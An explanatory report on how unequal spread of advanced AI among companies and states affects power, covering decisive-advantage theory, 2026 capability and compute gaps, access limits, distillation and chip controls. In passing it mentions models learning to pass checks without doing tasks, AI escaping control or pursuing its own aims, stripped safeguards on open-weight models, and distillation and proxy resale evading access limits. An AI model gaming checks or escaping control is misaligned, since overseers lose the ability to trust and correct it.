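# How unequal diffusion of advanced AI among several actors shapes competition and power

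## What does it mean for advanced AI to be spread unequally?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do intellectual work about as well as a skilled person, or better than any person. Companies and states in several countries are trying to build such systems. They differ in their money, staff and supply of specialised AI chips, and there is no particular reason to expect them to succeed at the same time. If they don't, diffusion will be unequal, meaning that several actors (companies, governments or groups of either) hold or use advanced AI but differ clearly in what their systems can do, how much of it they can run, or the terms on which they get it.

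Much of the early theory about advanced AI dealt with the simpler case in which one actor controls the most advanced system and nobody else has anything comparable. Most of the vocabulary for discussing AI and power comes from this single-owner assumption.

### The single-owner assumption

The assumption owes most to *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In one chapter, he asks whether the first project to build one would end up in charge of everything. He calls the position that project might reach a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and whatever else matters that is large enough to take control of the whole world. (The research organisation RAND uses a parallel term, decisive economic advantage, for a lead that widens through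 economic feedback until the follower cannot restore the balance.) Bostrom's standard is demanding, and it depends on what others have. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology that could have won someone the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The power to destroy is not enough either, because domination may require safety from every attack that others can mount now or later.

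An actor that fully uses a decisive advantage in AI creates a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows because everyone else enforces it. All of these can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. A singleton does not require a single owner of AI, because many owners could form one by agreement. A decisive lead also does not automatically produce a singleton. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and may have had a decisive military advantage, but it did not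 use that advantage to found a world state.

If no agent takes over the world, the outcome is multipolar. *Superintelligence 17*, a post for an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, notes that forecasting such a world requires additional information about how its agents interact. It also notes that the book gives the subject little space.

Bostrom supported the assumption of a single owner by comparing two durations. The first is the lag between the leading project and the runner-up. For six strategically important Cold War technologies, from the fission bomb to missiles with several independently aimed warheads, he put the lag between the superpowers at one to sixty months. The second is the takeoff, the time AI needs to climb from human level to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts hours or days, even a one-month lead lets the leader finish before anybody else begins. If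 it lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time.

In between, the answer is less obvious. In Bostrom's worked case, the climb from human level to "strong superintelligence" takes twelve months and the leader is six months ahead, so both projects are climbing at once for part of that time. The first nine months of each climb go on reaching the crossover, which *Superintelligence 6*, another of the reading-group posts, explains as the level from which most of the further improvement comes from the AI itself. The leader finishes at month twelve, but the follower, which started at month six, does not reach the crossover until month fifteen. For three months, the leader has a finished superintelligence while human engineers still do most of the work of improving the follower's AI. Bostrom thinks this would be enough for the leader to disable its rival for good.

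The example also shows the difference between calendar lag and capability gap, which are easy to confuse. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, and it stays at six months throughout. The capability gap, the difference between what the two systems can do at the same moment, becomes enormous. A follower can therefore be only a few months behind but far less capable if the curve is steep enough.

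Critics doubted that one project could improve so much faster than everyone else. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, reports the economist Robin Hanson's objection that intelligence is just our name for being good at many mental tasks by means of many separate modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". On this view, innovation is too dispersed for a lone project to outpace the world. In the discussion under Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but short of that he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. These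 objections challenge Bostrom's premise that progress in one place can be far quicker than progress everywhere else, but not his reasoning about what would follow if it were.

Some writing on advanced AI still concludes that one actor could gain decisive power. *The free world must prevail*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's series *Situational Awareness*, opens by claiming that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the first superintelligence to the first nuclear arsenal, which its owner has a strong incentive to use before the rival gets one. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that most plausible scenarios in which artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the breadth of a human mind) comes soon lean towards a single centre of power, either a project run closely with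 a government or an AI that escapes control.

Writers on economics tend to assume that wealth will have many owners, unlike the literature in which a single actor holds power. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), many recent discussions of the economy after AGI assume, explicitly or implicitly, a world of many AIs, because wealth and ownership lose their meaning once a singleton holds everything.

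### Near-equals and unequals

The usual alternative to the single owner is a crowd. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, published by the research group AI Impacts, paraphrased an argument that he had heard on several occasions. Growth will be continuous, as in the Industrial Revolution, and will spread through trade and theft. No project will dominate, because there will always be others "only slightly less powerful", and coalitions of them will hold the frontrunner in check. (Kokotajlo's title shows that the argument did not persuade him.)

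That argument depends almost entirely on the rivals being only slightly behind the leader. If they are, two or three of them together plausibly outweigh the leader, and a customer who dislikes one supplier can get nearly the same product from another. If they are far behind, having many of them may not help much. Ten actors with AI at the level of a competent engineer would not obviously match one whose AI invents things that no engineer can follow, though they might if they had enough AI or if their task was easy. That would have to be shown separately, because the argument assumes the actors are nearly equal.

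The common terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" refer to the number of actors, which makes it hard to see how unequal those actors are. *The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, sorts its scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and by whether AI is developed by one dominant actor or several competing ones. A scenario with one strong developer and four weak competitors fits neither of the last two categories well.

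A more formal treatment leaves the same space empty. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely it is that a single superintelligence will shape the future, and they treat the AIs themselves as the actors. In their simplest model the first sufficiently powerful AI attacks all potential rivals as soon as it can. The second AI survives only if its defence is ready in time. With *AT* for the time needed to prepare an attack, *DT* for the time needed to prepare a defence and *LT* for the second AI's lag, a single winner emerges when

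*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

With an average lag (*LT*) of 60 units of time, an attack that takes 6 and a defence that takes 3, a single winner is nearly certain in the model. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the probability falls to about 0.3 per cent. Inequality, represented by *LT*, therefore strongly affects who survives the fight, but it plays no role afterwards. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that any surviving AI will eventually improve itself into a superintelligence, so the result is either one superintelligence or several. This assumption rules out a lasting arrangement in which one party has a superintelligence and another has something much weaker.

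Advanced AI can stay unequally spread among several actors only if the leader cannot or does not want to disable the others, and the followers cannot catch up quickly. Neither condition is far-fetched. The United States met the first for the four years of its nuclear monopoly.

### Human-level, superhuman, and both at once

Human-level AI does cognitive work about as well as a skilled human across most fields. Superhuman AI clearly outperforms the best humans, but the term needs a named field, since chess programs have been superhuman at chess for many years and can't do anything else. Superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is superhuman by a wide margin in nearly every field. The leader is the actor with the most capable AI, and a follower is an actor that has advanced AI but is behind the leader.

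The same AI system can be superhuman in one field and weak in another, partly because of how developers train it. A common method is to have a model (the trained program) attempt many tasks and to reinforce whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can easily check the result, as with a calculation or software that passes or fails its tests. It is less effective when checking takes human judgement, or when the model learns to pass the check without doing the task. In one of CFG's imagined scenarios, models trained this way excel at coding and mathematics but still make confident errors, such as claiming that bowling balls float. Every new field needs its own checking program, and what a model learns in one field carries over poorly to the next.

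One developer may be ahead in software and another in biology, so calling either one "the leader" is a simplification. Which lead matters depends on what the two are competing for. Nobody knows how long this unevenness will last as systems improve.

### Four ways of being unequal

The most obvious difference between AI systems is capability, the quality of what a system can do. Even a moderate difference can matter a great deal, as in a 2014 chess match described by a commenter under Grace's post. The grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, assisted by an older chess program rated around 3050, played the strongest program of the time, rated 3290, and lost by 3.5 points to 0.5. Under the standard rating formula, a 240-point advantage gives the stronger side an expected score of about 80 per cent, so the human partner made no visible difference to the result. Four games are weak evidence, and in chess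 one side's gain is the other's loss. In book-keeping, the same superiority might be worth almost nothing, because the weaker program already gets the sums right.

Two actors with identical AI systems may still have AI workforces of very different sizes, because AI runs on compute (chips, data centres and electric power). An actor with ten times the compute can run roughly ten times as many copies of the same model. The atomic bomb shows why quantity matters as well as quality. One participant in the same discussion thought that the United States might have been able to dominate the world with the few bombs it had in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Neither can prove the point, but the second exposes a weakness in the first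 argument, because a superior weapon decides little if its owner has only a handful and the opponent is large.

An actor may also face an access gap, a difference between the systems that exist and those it is allowed or able to use. The owner of a system decides whether outsiders may rent it, at what price and with which functions switched off. Even giving a model away can leave a gap. In one of CFG's scenarios a company releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run, but keeps back the software that turns it into a reliable agent able to carry out long tasks. Outsiders then have the same model as the company and a worse product. (In the scenario they soon write substitutes of their own, so this particular gap does not last.)

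Deployment is the extent to which an actor puts AI to productive work. In CFG's gradual scenario, fitting AI into complex business processes takes years because firms must adapt the software, review its security and train their staff. Two hospitals might rent the same system on the same terms, but one has spent two years connecting it to patient records and teaching its doctors when to distrust it, while the other uses it only to draft letters. Their patients would notice a difference that testing the model would not reveal.

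An actor that leads in one of these respects may lag in another. A state could own the best model but have too few chips to run it widely, while a neighbour with a mediocre model uses it in every factory. Quantity can sometimes make up for capability, as when a thousand competent analysts read more documents than one brilliant analyst, but not when the task is to find a proof that none of the thousand would ever find. How much a follower can do depends a good deal on which of these cases is typical.

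### Three actors and two questions

The comparisons here use three imagined actors. A owns a system that is superhuman in most fields, B owns a human-level system, and C owns none and rents from A or B. Owning a system here means holding the trained model and enough compute to run it, and deciding who else may use it. A and B might be rival companies with C as their customer, or two great powers with C as a smaller state that depends on one of them. All three are people and institutions. If A's system began to pursue its own aims, as Bostrom fears a superintelligence might, it would become a fourth actor, and A would no longer hold the lead.

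The first question about these actors is who gains economically: whether A collects most of the new wealth, whether B can earn anything with an inferior product, and how much of the value C keeps after paying the rent. The second is who can coerce whom, by force, by sabotage or by threatening to cut off supply.

If A is the only owner of advanced AI, it can take whatever gains it chooses and coerce everyone else. Once B also has advanced AI, how much an actor benefits may no longer match how well it can resist coercion. C might benefit greatly from renting excellent AI cheaply because A and B compete for its business, but still be vulnerable to coercion by whichever supplier its hospitals and power stations rely on. B might sell almost nothing because customers prefer A's system, yet be able to defend itself well enough that A leaves it alone.

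## How far apart are the actors today, and who may use the strongest systems?

In late 2026, the real actors fall roughly into three groups, though less neatly than A, B and C. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models and rent most of them out as closed models, keeping the trained parameters to themselves. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) come next, and give away many of their best models as open-weight models. Almost everyone else uses models from one of these two groups. Published estimates of the gap between the American and Chinese companies range from almost nothing to nine months, mostly because they measure different things.

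### The lag on general tests

Many of the estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch reports that American developers have built every model at the frontier of this index since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

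In May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones instead and found a lag of only four months. This comparison covers different models, since Meta's Llama 2 was open-weight but American, and Alibaba sells some of its Qwen models only as a service. The periods also differ, as the seven-month lag is an average over several years, while the four-month lag is for January to May 2026. Epoch had earlier found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so they had slipped back slightly.

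The result also depends on what counts as catching up. For each day of the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has an estimated score of 151.6, just above GPT-5 and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). These scores are uncertain by several points, so Kimi K2.6 may be as good as some of the models listed above it. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of repeated calculations on resampled test results. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the lag would have been six months.

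Developers also release models weeks or months apart, so capabilities rise in steps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that the estimated lag is too short if the follower's model is matched to the next frontier model above it, and too long if it is matched to the one below. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through the data.

Epoch thinks its estimate of a four-month gap may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it cautions that people running private tests often access Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting may make those models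 look worse than they are.

### The lag in hacking

Governments have measured the gap themselves in cybersecurity, where a follower's progress worries them most. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models in two ways. The first test had 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that normally require ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

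DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when new. AISI gives the network tests less weight because it has fewer of them and because a model may stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. Still, a follower whose model can do each step but not the whole operation is worse off than its score on short tasks suggests.

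The lag of four to seven months that AISI measured was shorter than the six to ten months it had found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In the same summer, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be true, because AISI measured how many months the model trailed and CAISI measured how much less capable it was. GLM-5.2 reached the level of February's models quickly, but the strongest models had improved greatly since then. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match them.

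Later tests fit this picture. According to The Decoder, the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it well ahead of earlier open-weight models but far behind the leading American ones. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a version of its index limited to cyber tests. Epoch and AISI used different tests and models, so the difference between their figures is not evidence that the lag grew over the summer. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a test unrelated to hacking, which measures visual reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

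### Nine months, or 3 per cent

The highest published figure for the Chinese lag, nine months, comes from a late November 2026 article in Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and suggests that the lag could grow to nine if American curbs on chip rental and on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) hold Chinese developers back. This is a conditional forecast, and the article shows no calculation behind it. It also cites Epoch's six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as a gap in "intelligence" generally, but that figure appears to be for hacking alone.

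The Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, quoted by Tom's Hardware, is better evidence that the leaders were pulling away. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, although Chinese models had competed near the top on many tasks a few months earlier. Even this gap is hard to interpret, because Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, and Chinese models do somewhat worse on some of the new tests.

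Other reports say the gap has almost disappeared. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which called the difference in performance "effectively closed" and put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts it at about 3 per cent in October. But percentage differences in test scores are a poor guide to how far ahead anyone is. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 was about 5 per cent below GPT-5.5 Pro, the best American model of the spring. By the same measure, GPT-4 was only 16 per cent below GPT-5, yet few people who have used both would call them nearly equal.

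The gap can also vanish when the task is easy. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes a test in which seven American and Chinese models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the models got every function right, though their prices differed widely. The difference in capability would not matter to a shop owner, but it might matter a great deal to someone looking for flaws in a web browser.

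Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, thinks fear explains much of the talk of China catching up. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* notes that evaluations kept showing Chinese models behind over the past year, while people in Washington kept describing China as catching up, often pointing to its engineers, its electricity or the popularity of its free models. These factors may matter for other reasons, but they do not measure what the best model can do. The most defensible estimate for late 2026 puts Chinese models six or seven months behind the publicly released American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates the gap at six and a half months, based on dozens of tests.

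### Who holds the compute

The difference in compute is much larger than the difference in model quality. In the latest count, from October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18 per cent for all other countries. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives older shares, for May 2025, of 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. Those shares were based on the performance of chip clusters, so the two counts do not show that China's share fell by a third.

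China's share is lower still when measured by chip ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, against more than 70 per cent for five American companies, including about a quarter for Google. These figures leave out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

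ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. 80,000 Hours gives the same ratio for the two countries as a whole, but Epoch puts that ratio at about seven to one. The larger ratio makes more sense as a comparison of laboratories.

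The leading American developers also differ in how much compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are uncertain enough that Google DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Anthropic sells one of the world's strongest models but, unlike the imaginary A, depends on a competitor, Google, for part of its compute.

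Countries outside the United States and China have little AI capacity of their own to rely on. Segal counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. He says the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to become strong in some part of the supply chain, but he doubts they can become independent. For now, most of them are in C's position.

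### Who could use what in 2026

For an actor in that position, the terms of access matter as much as the state of the technology, and in 2026 both developers and governments tightened them. Anthropic limited its April release of Claude Mythos Preview, which 80,000 Hours calls the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns. In June, the US government issued an order on two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also vetted customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Through the order and the vetting, the government took over part of the sellers' decision about who may rent a strong model.

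Ordinary buyers could use at least some of the general-purpose models. Businessweek's coffee-shop test, which used July's best models, included Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the budget version of OpenAI's model. By late November, Tom's Hardware listed Fable 5.2 as the leading publicly available model.

China also reportedly planned to limit the use of its models abroad. El Financiero reported talk that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models, which companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase had already adopted. In late November a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was still the strongest open-weight model, so China had not closed off its best work by then. But some Chinese companies hold models back for their own reasons, including Alibaba, which offers its large Qwen 4 only as a service.

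When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave users different levels of access to the same model. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI said it planned to expand access and loosen these safeguards over time. This kind of restriction is easier to maintain than a ban on the whole model because most customers never notice it. It also means that two customers with access to Astra may be using quite different systems.

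Restrictions on closed models work only until someone publishes an equivalent. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, it cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks from security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 per attack. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but apparently no open-weight ones.

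There are other ways around the restrictions. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Anthropic's Claude through foreign proxies. An actor with modest hardware can also wait. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

### What the laboratories keep for themselves

Nearly all these measurements start from a model's release date, but the developer has usually had the model for some time by then. Epoch says that leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for reasons of safety, business or competition. Its index covers only models with enough public test results, so an unreleased system normally has no score. For example, Epoch's data include a Google DeepMind system for mathematics research, announced in May 2026, that is marked as unreleased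 and has no score.

ChinaTalk argues that this makes the American lead look shorter than it is. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, so its author adds two months to the measured seven. Suppose that an American laboratory finishes a model in January and sells it from March, and a Chinese company finishes and publishes an equal one in October. The public record shows a lag of seven months, but the real lag is nine. (The match with the figure from Tom's Hardware is a coincidence. That was a forecast for public models, and if it came true, ChinaTalk's two months would come on top.)

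The two-month figure is a personal estimate that outsiders have no good way to check. The delay probably varies by model, and regulation could lengthen it. ChinaTalk considers a policy of holding new models back longer for testing, and points out that this would not slow the growth of capabilities. Laboratories would continue to use the models while their customers waited.

Even after release, customers get less than the laboratory has. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning, mainly so that competitors cannot train on it. The laboratories also have the hardware to use their unreleased models heavily. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training, according to Epoch, and the rest to serve roughly a billion users.

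### Human-level or superhuman?

Today's leading models perform about as well as a skilled human on many tasks whose results a computer can check, and in some cases the followers' models do too. Turning Firefox's security fixes into working attacks is specialist work.

People disagree about whether today's AI systems match humans across most fields, as the label "human-level" requires, partly because the answer depends on what one counts. In Epoch's furniture test, the best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, but that still leaves one question in five wrong. Models also still invent facts often enough that Artificial Analysis scores them on it. The tests also leave out much of what makes a job hard. AISI's simulated networks, for example, have no defenders who notice the intruder and respond. One may reasonably call these systems human-level based on the tests, but someone who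 considers a whole job, with its long plans and unclear goals, may disagree.

The case for calling any known system superhuman across most fields is weaker. Segal treats superintelligence as hypothetical. He reports that many leaders of the top laboratories think it could arrive within three to five years if larger models keep improving at a predictable rate, but that other researchers are more sceptical.

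If that is right, nobody is in A's position yet. The American and Chinese laboratories are all in B's position, though some are clearly stronger than others, and the seven-month gap is between systems of broadly the same kind.

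## What lets followers catch up, and what lets a leader pull away?

A follower six or seven months behind the leader might be making the same discoveries independently, or it might be learning them from the leader. The difference matters because the leader can only cut off what the follower gets from it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways for a laboratory with little compute to stay close to one with a lot. It can improve its algorithms and data faster than the leader, copy the leader's innovations, or use the leader's models, for example by training on text they produce. Only the first can take it past the leader, though catching up makes it easier to overtake later.

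According to Epoch, new training methods narrow the gap between laboratories only if they help the poorer laboratory much more than the richer one. If a method doubles what everybody can do with a chip, a laboratory with ten times as many chips as its rival still has ten times the effective compute.

### How the leader's knowledge gets out

Using published methods is probably the cheapest way for followers to catch up, because they don't have to pay for the failed experiments that led to those methods. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who says that some Chinese companies started building large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many needed about six months to get close to the best open-weight models. A leader can stop publishing, but its product releases still show everyone what is possible.

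Employees who change employers bring knowledge that published papers leave out, such as which promising ideas turned out to be useless. Confidentiality agreements protect documents better than know-how, and California law, which applies where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most agreements that would stop employees from joining a competitor. It is hard to measure how much this movement helps followers catch up, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's progress came from what a new hire knew or from an idea it developed itself.

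An open-weight release gives followers the finished model. In January 2025, DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1, along with six smaller models distilled from it, under a licence that lets anybody use and change them. But running a downloaded model may still need hardware that few people have. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, while the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models fits on one. A small hospital could run Kimi K3 only through a hosting company.

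Open-weight models also let knowledge flow back to the leader's own country. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, points out that Western laboratories can lawfully train on the outputs of Chinese open models but not on those of GPT or Claude. If the Chinese models draw on GPT and Claude, smaller American companies may be getting some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's work through them.

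Stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters) would give a follower the whole model at once, including any abilities the developer keeps from customers. The thief would still need chips to run it, and might not know how to build a newer version when the stolen one became outdated. The main defence is security at the laboratory, and Anthropic's policy requires stricter security as its models become more capable. Commey counts theft among the ways to get a withheld model but does not estimate how often it happens, and neither thieves nor victims have much reason to disclose it.

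### Distillation

To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says "synthetic data" would be a better name, because the original 2015 technique trained a weaker model to match a stronger one's output probabilities. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

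In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of holding 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified these counts.

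The NSA, CISA and the FBI make a much stronger claim about what distillation has achieved. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and says that it greatly shortens their development times. But the advisory is carelessly written in places. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which came out seven months after R1.

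The timing also fits the claim poorly. By SCSP's rough reading of Epoch's index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before the known campaigns, and the gap widened during their first year. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened further without distillation. SCSP says that convergence on benchmarks can't be used to tell the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering.

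People who work with these methods tend to think distillation matters less. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, says that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Zyphra also distils because it is much cheaper than paying human experts to write examples, and the author suspects that Chinese laboratories do it for the same reason. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete stop to distillation would be a temporary setback. It would hurt independent laboratories most, because large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

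There may soon be better evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new defences had cut the data distillers obtain by around 90 to 99 per cent. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, which carries a Reuters report, the company restricted access to Claude's reasoning and banned tens of thousands of accounts. It also named Z.ai as having tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. The figures are Anthropic's own and cover only Claude. But if they are roughly right and distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy, Chinese models trained since October should fall noticeably further behind. The United States tightened its chip controls a month later, however, so it will be hard to tell how much of any wider gap is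 due to the new defences.

### Chips, bought or rented

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since the early 2020s. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of these chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that data centres there rented computing time to Chinese companies that could not buy the chips. A 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly address whether renting counted as such an export.

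A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips used in data centres that provide significant compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also covers intermediaries who train models for such companies. TechCrunch calculated the threshold at about 750 H100s, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than a two-thousandth of what Epoch estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

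The threshold may be hard to enforce because it applies to one data centre or a linked group, so a company might rent smaller amounts at many separate sites. This would work better for serving customers than for training a single large model, which requires the chips to exchange data constantly. Smuggling also continues, and Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* mentions recent Nvidia chips found in a data centre used by China Telecom. Even so, the curbs seem to be having some effect. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases for lack of chips, and a Bloomberg report that the region's data centres now have spare capacity.

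Chinese chips offer a partial way around chip controls. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's processors, but Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs 50 quadrillion. On that measure alone, it takes 25 of the Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. Chip controls also work slowly. Commey points out that they may delay the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

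### What widens the gap

A leader's most obvious advantage is compute, though research probably speeds up less than proportionally as compute grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a mathematical model of a leading country and a follower, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed. On that assumption, the sixteenfold compute advantage that the Institute for Progress estimates for American laboratories would still make their research four times as fast, and the gains would accumulate every month.

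Secrecy widens the gap by cutting off ways for followers to learn from the leader. A leader can publish less, hide its models' reasoning, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do, or keep its best model in house. Keeping the model in house means giving up the income from selling it, but selling it gives rivals a model to distil and a tool for their own research. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, for its own software development.

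Such tools matter most if AI begins to speed up AI research itself. Gan's scale of capability runs from 0, where AI automates the engineering of machine-learning systems, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to climb the scale and spends about 15 of those months reaching the halfway point. On this curve, a follower that stayed exactly six months behind would trail by 0.06 when the leader was at 0 and by 0.71, about twelve times as much, when the leader reached 1.

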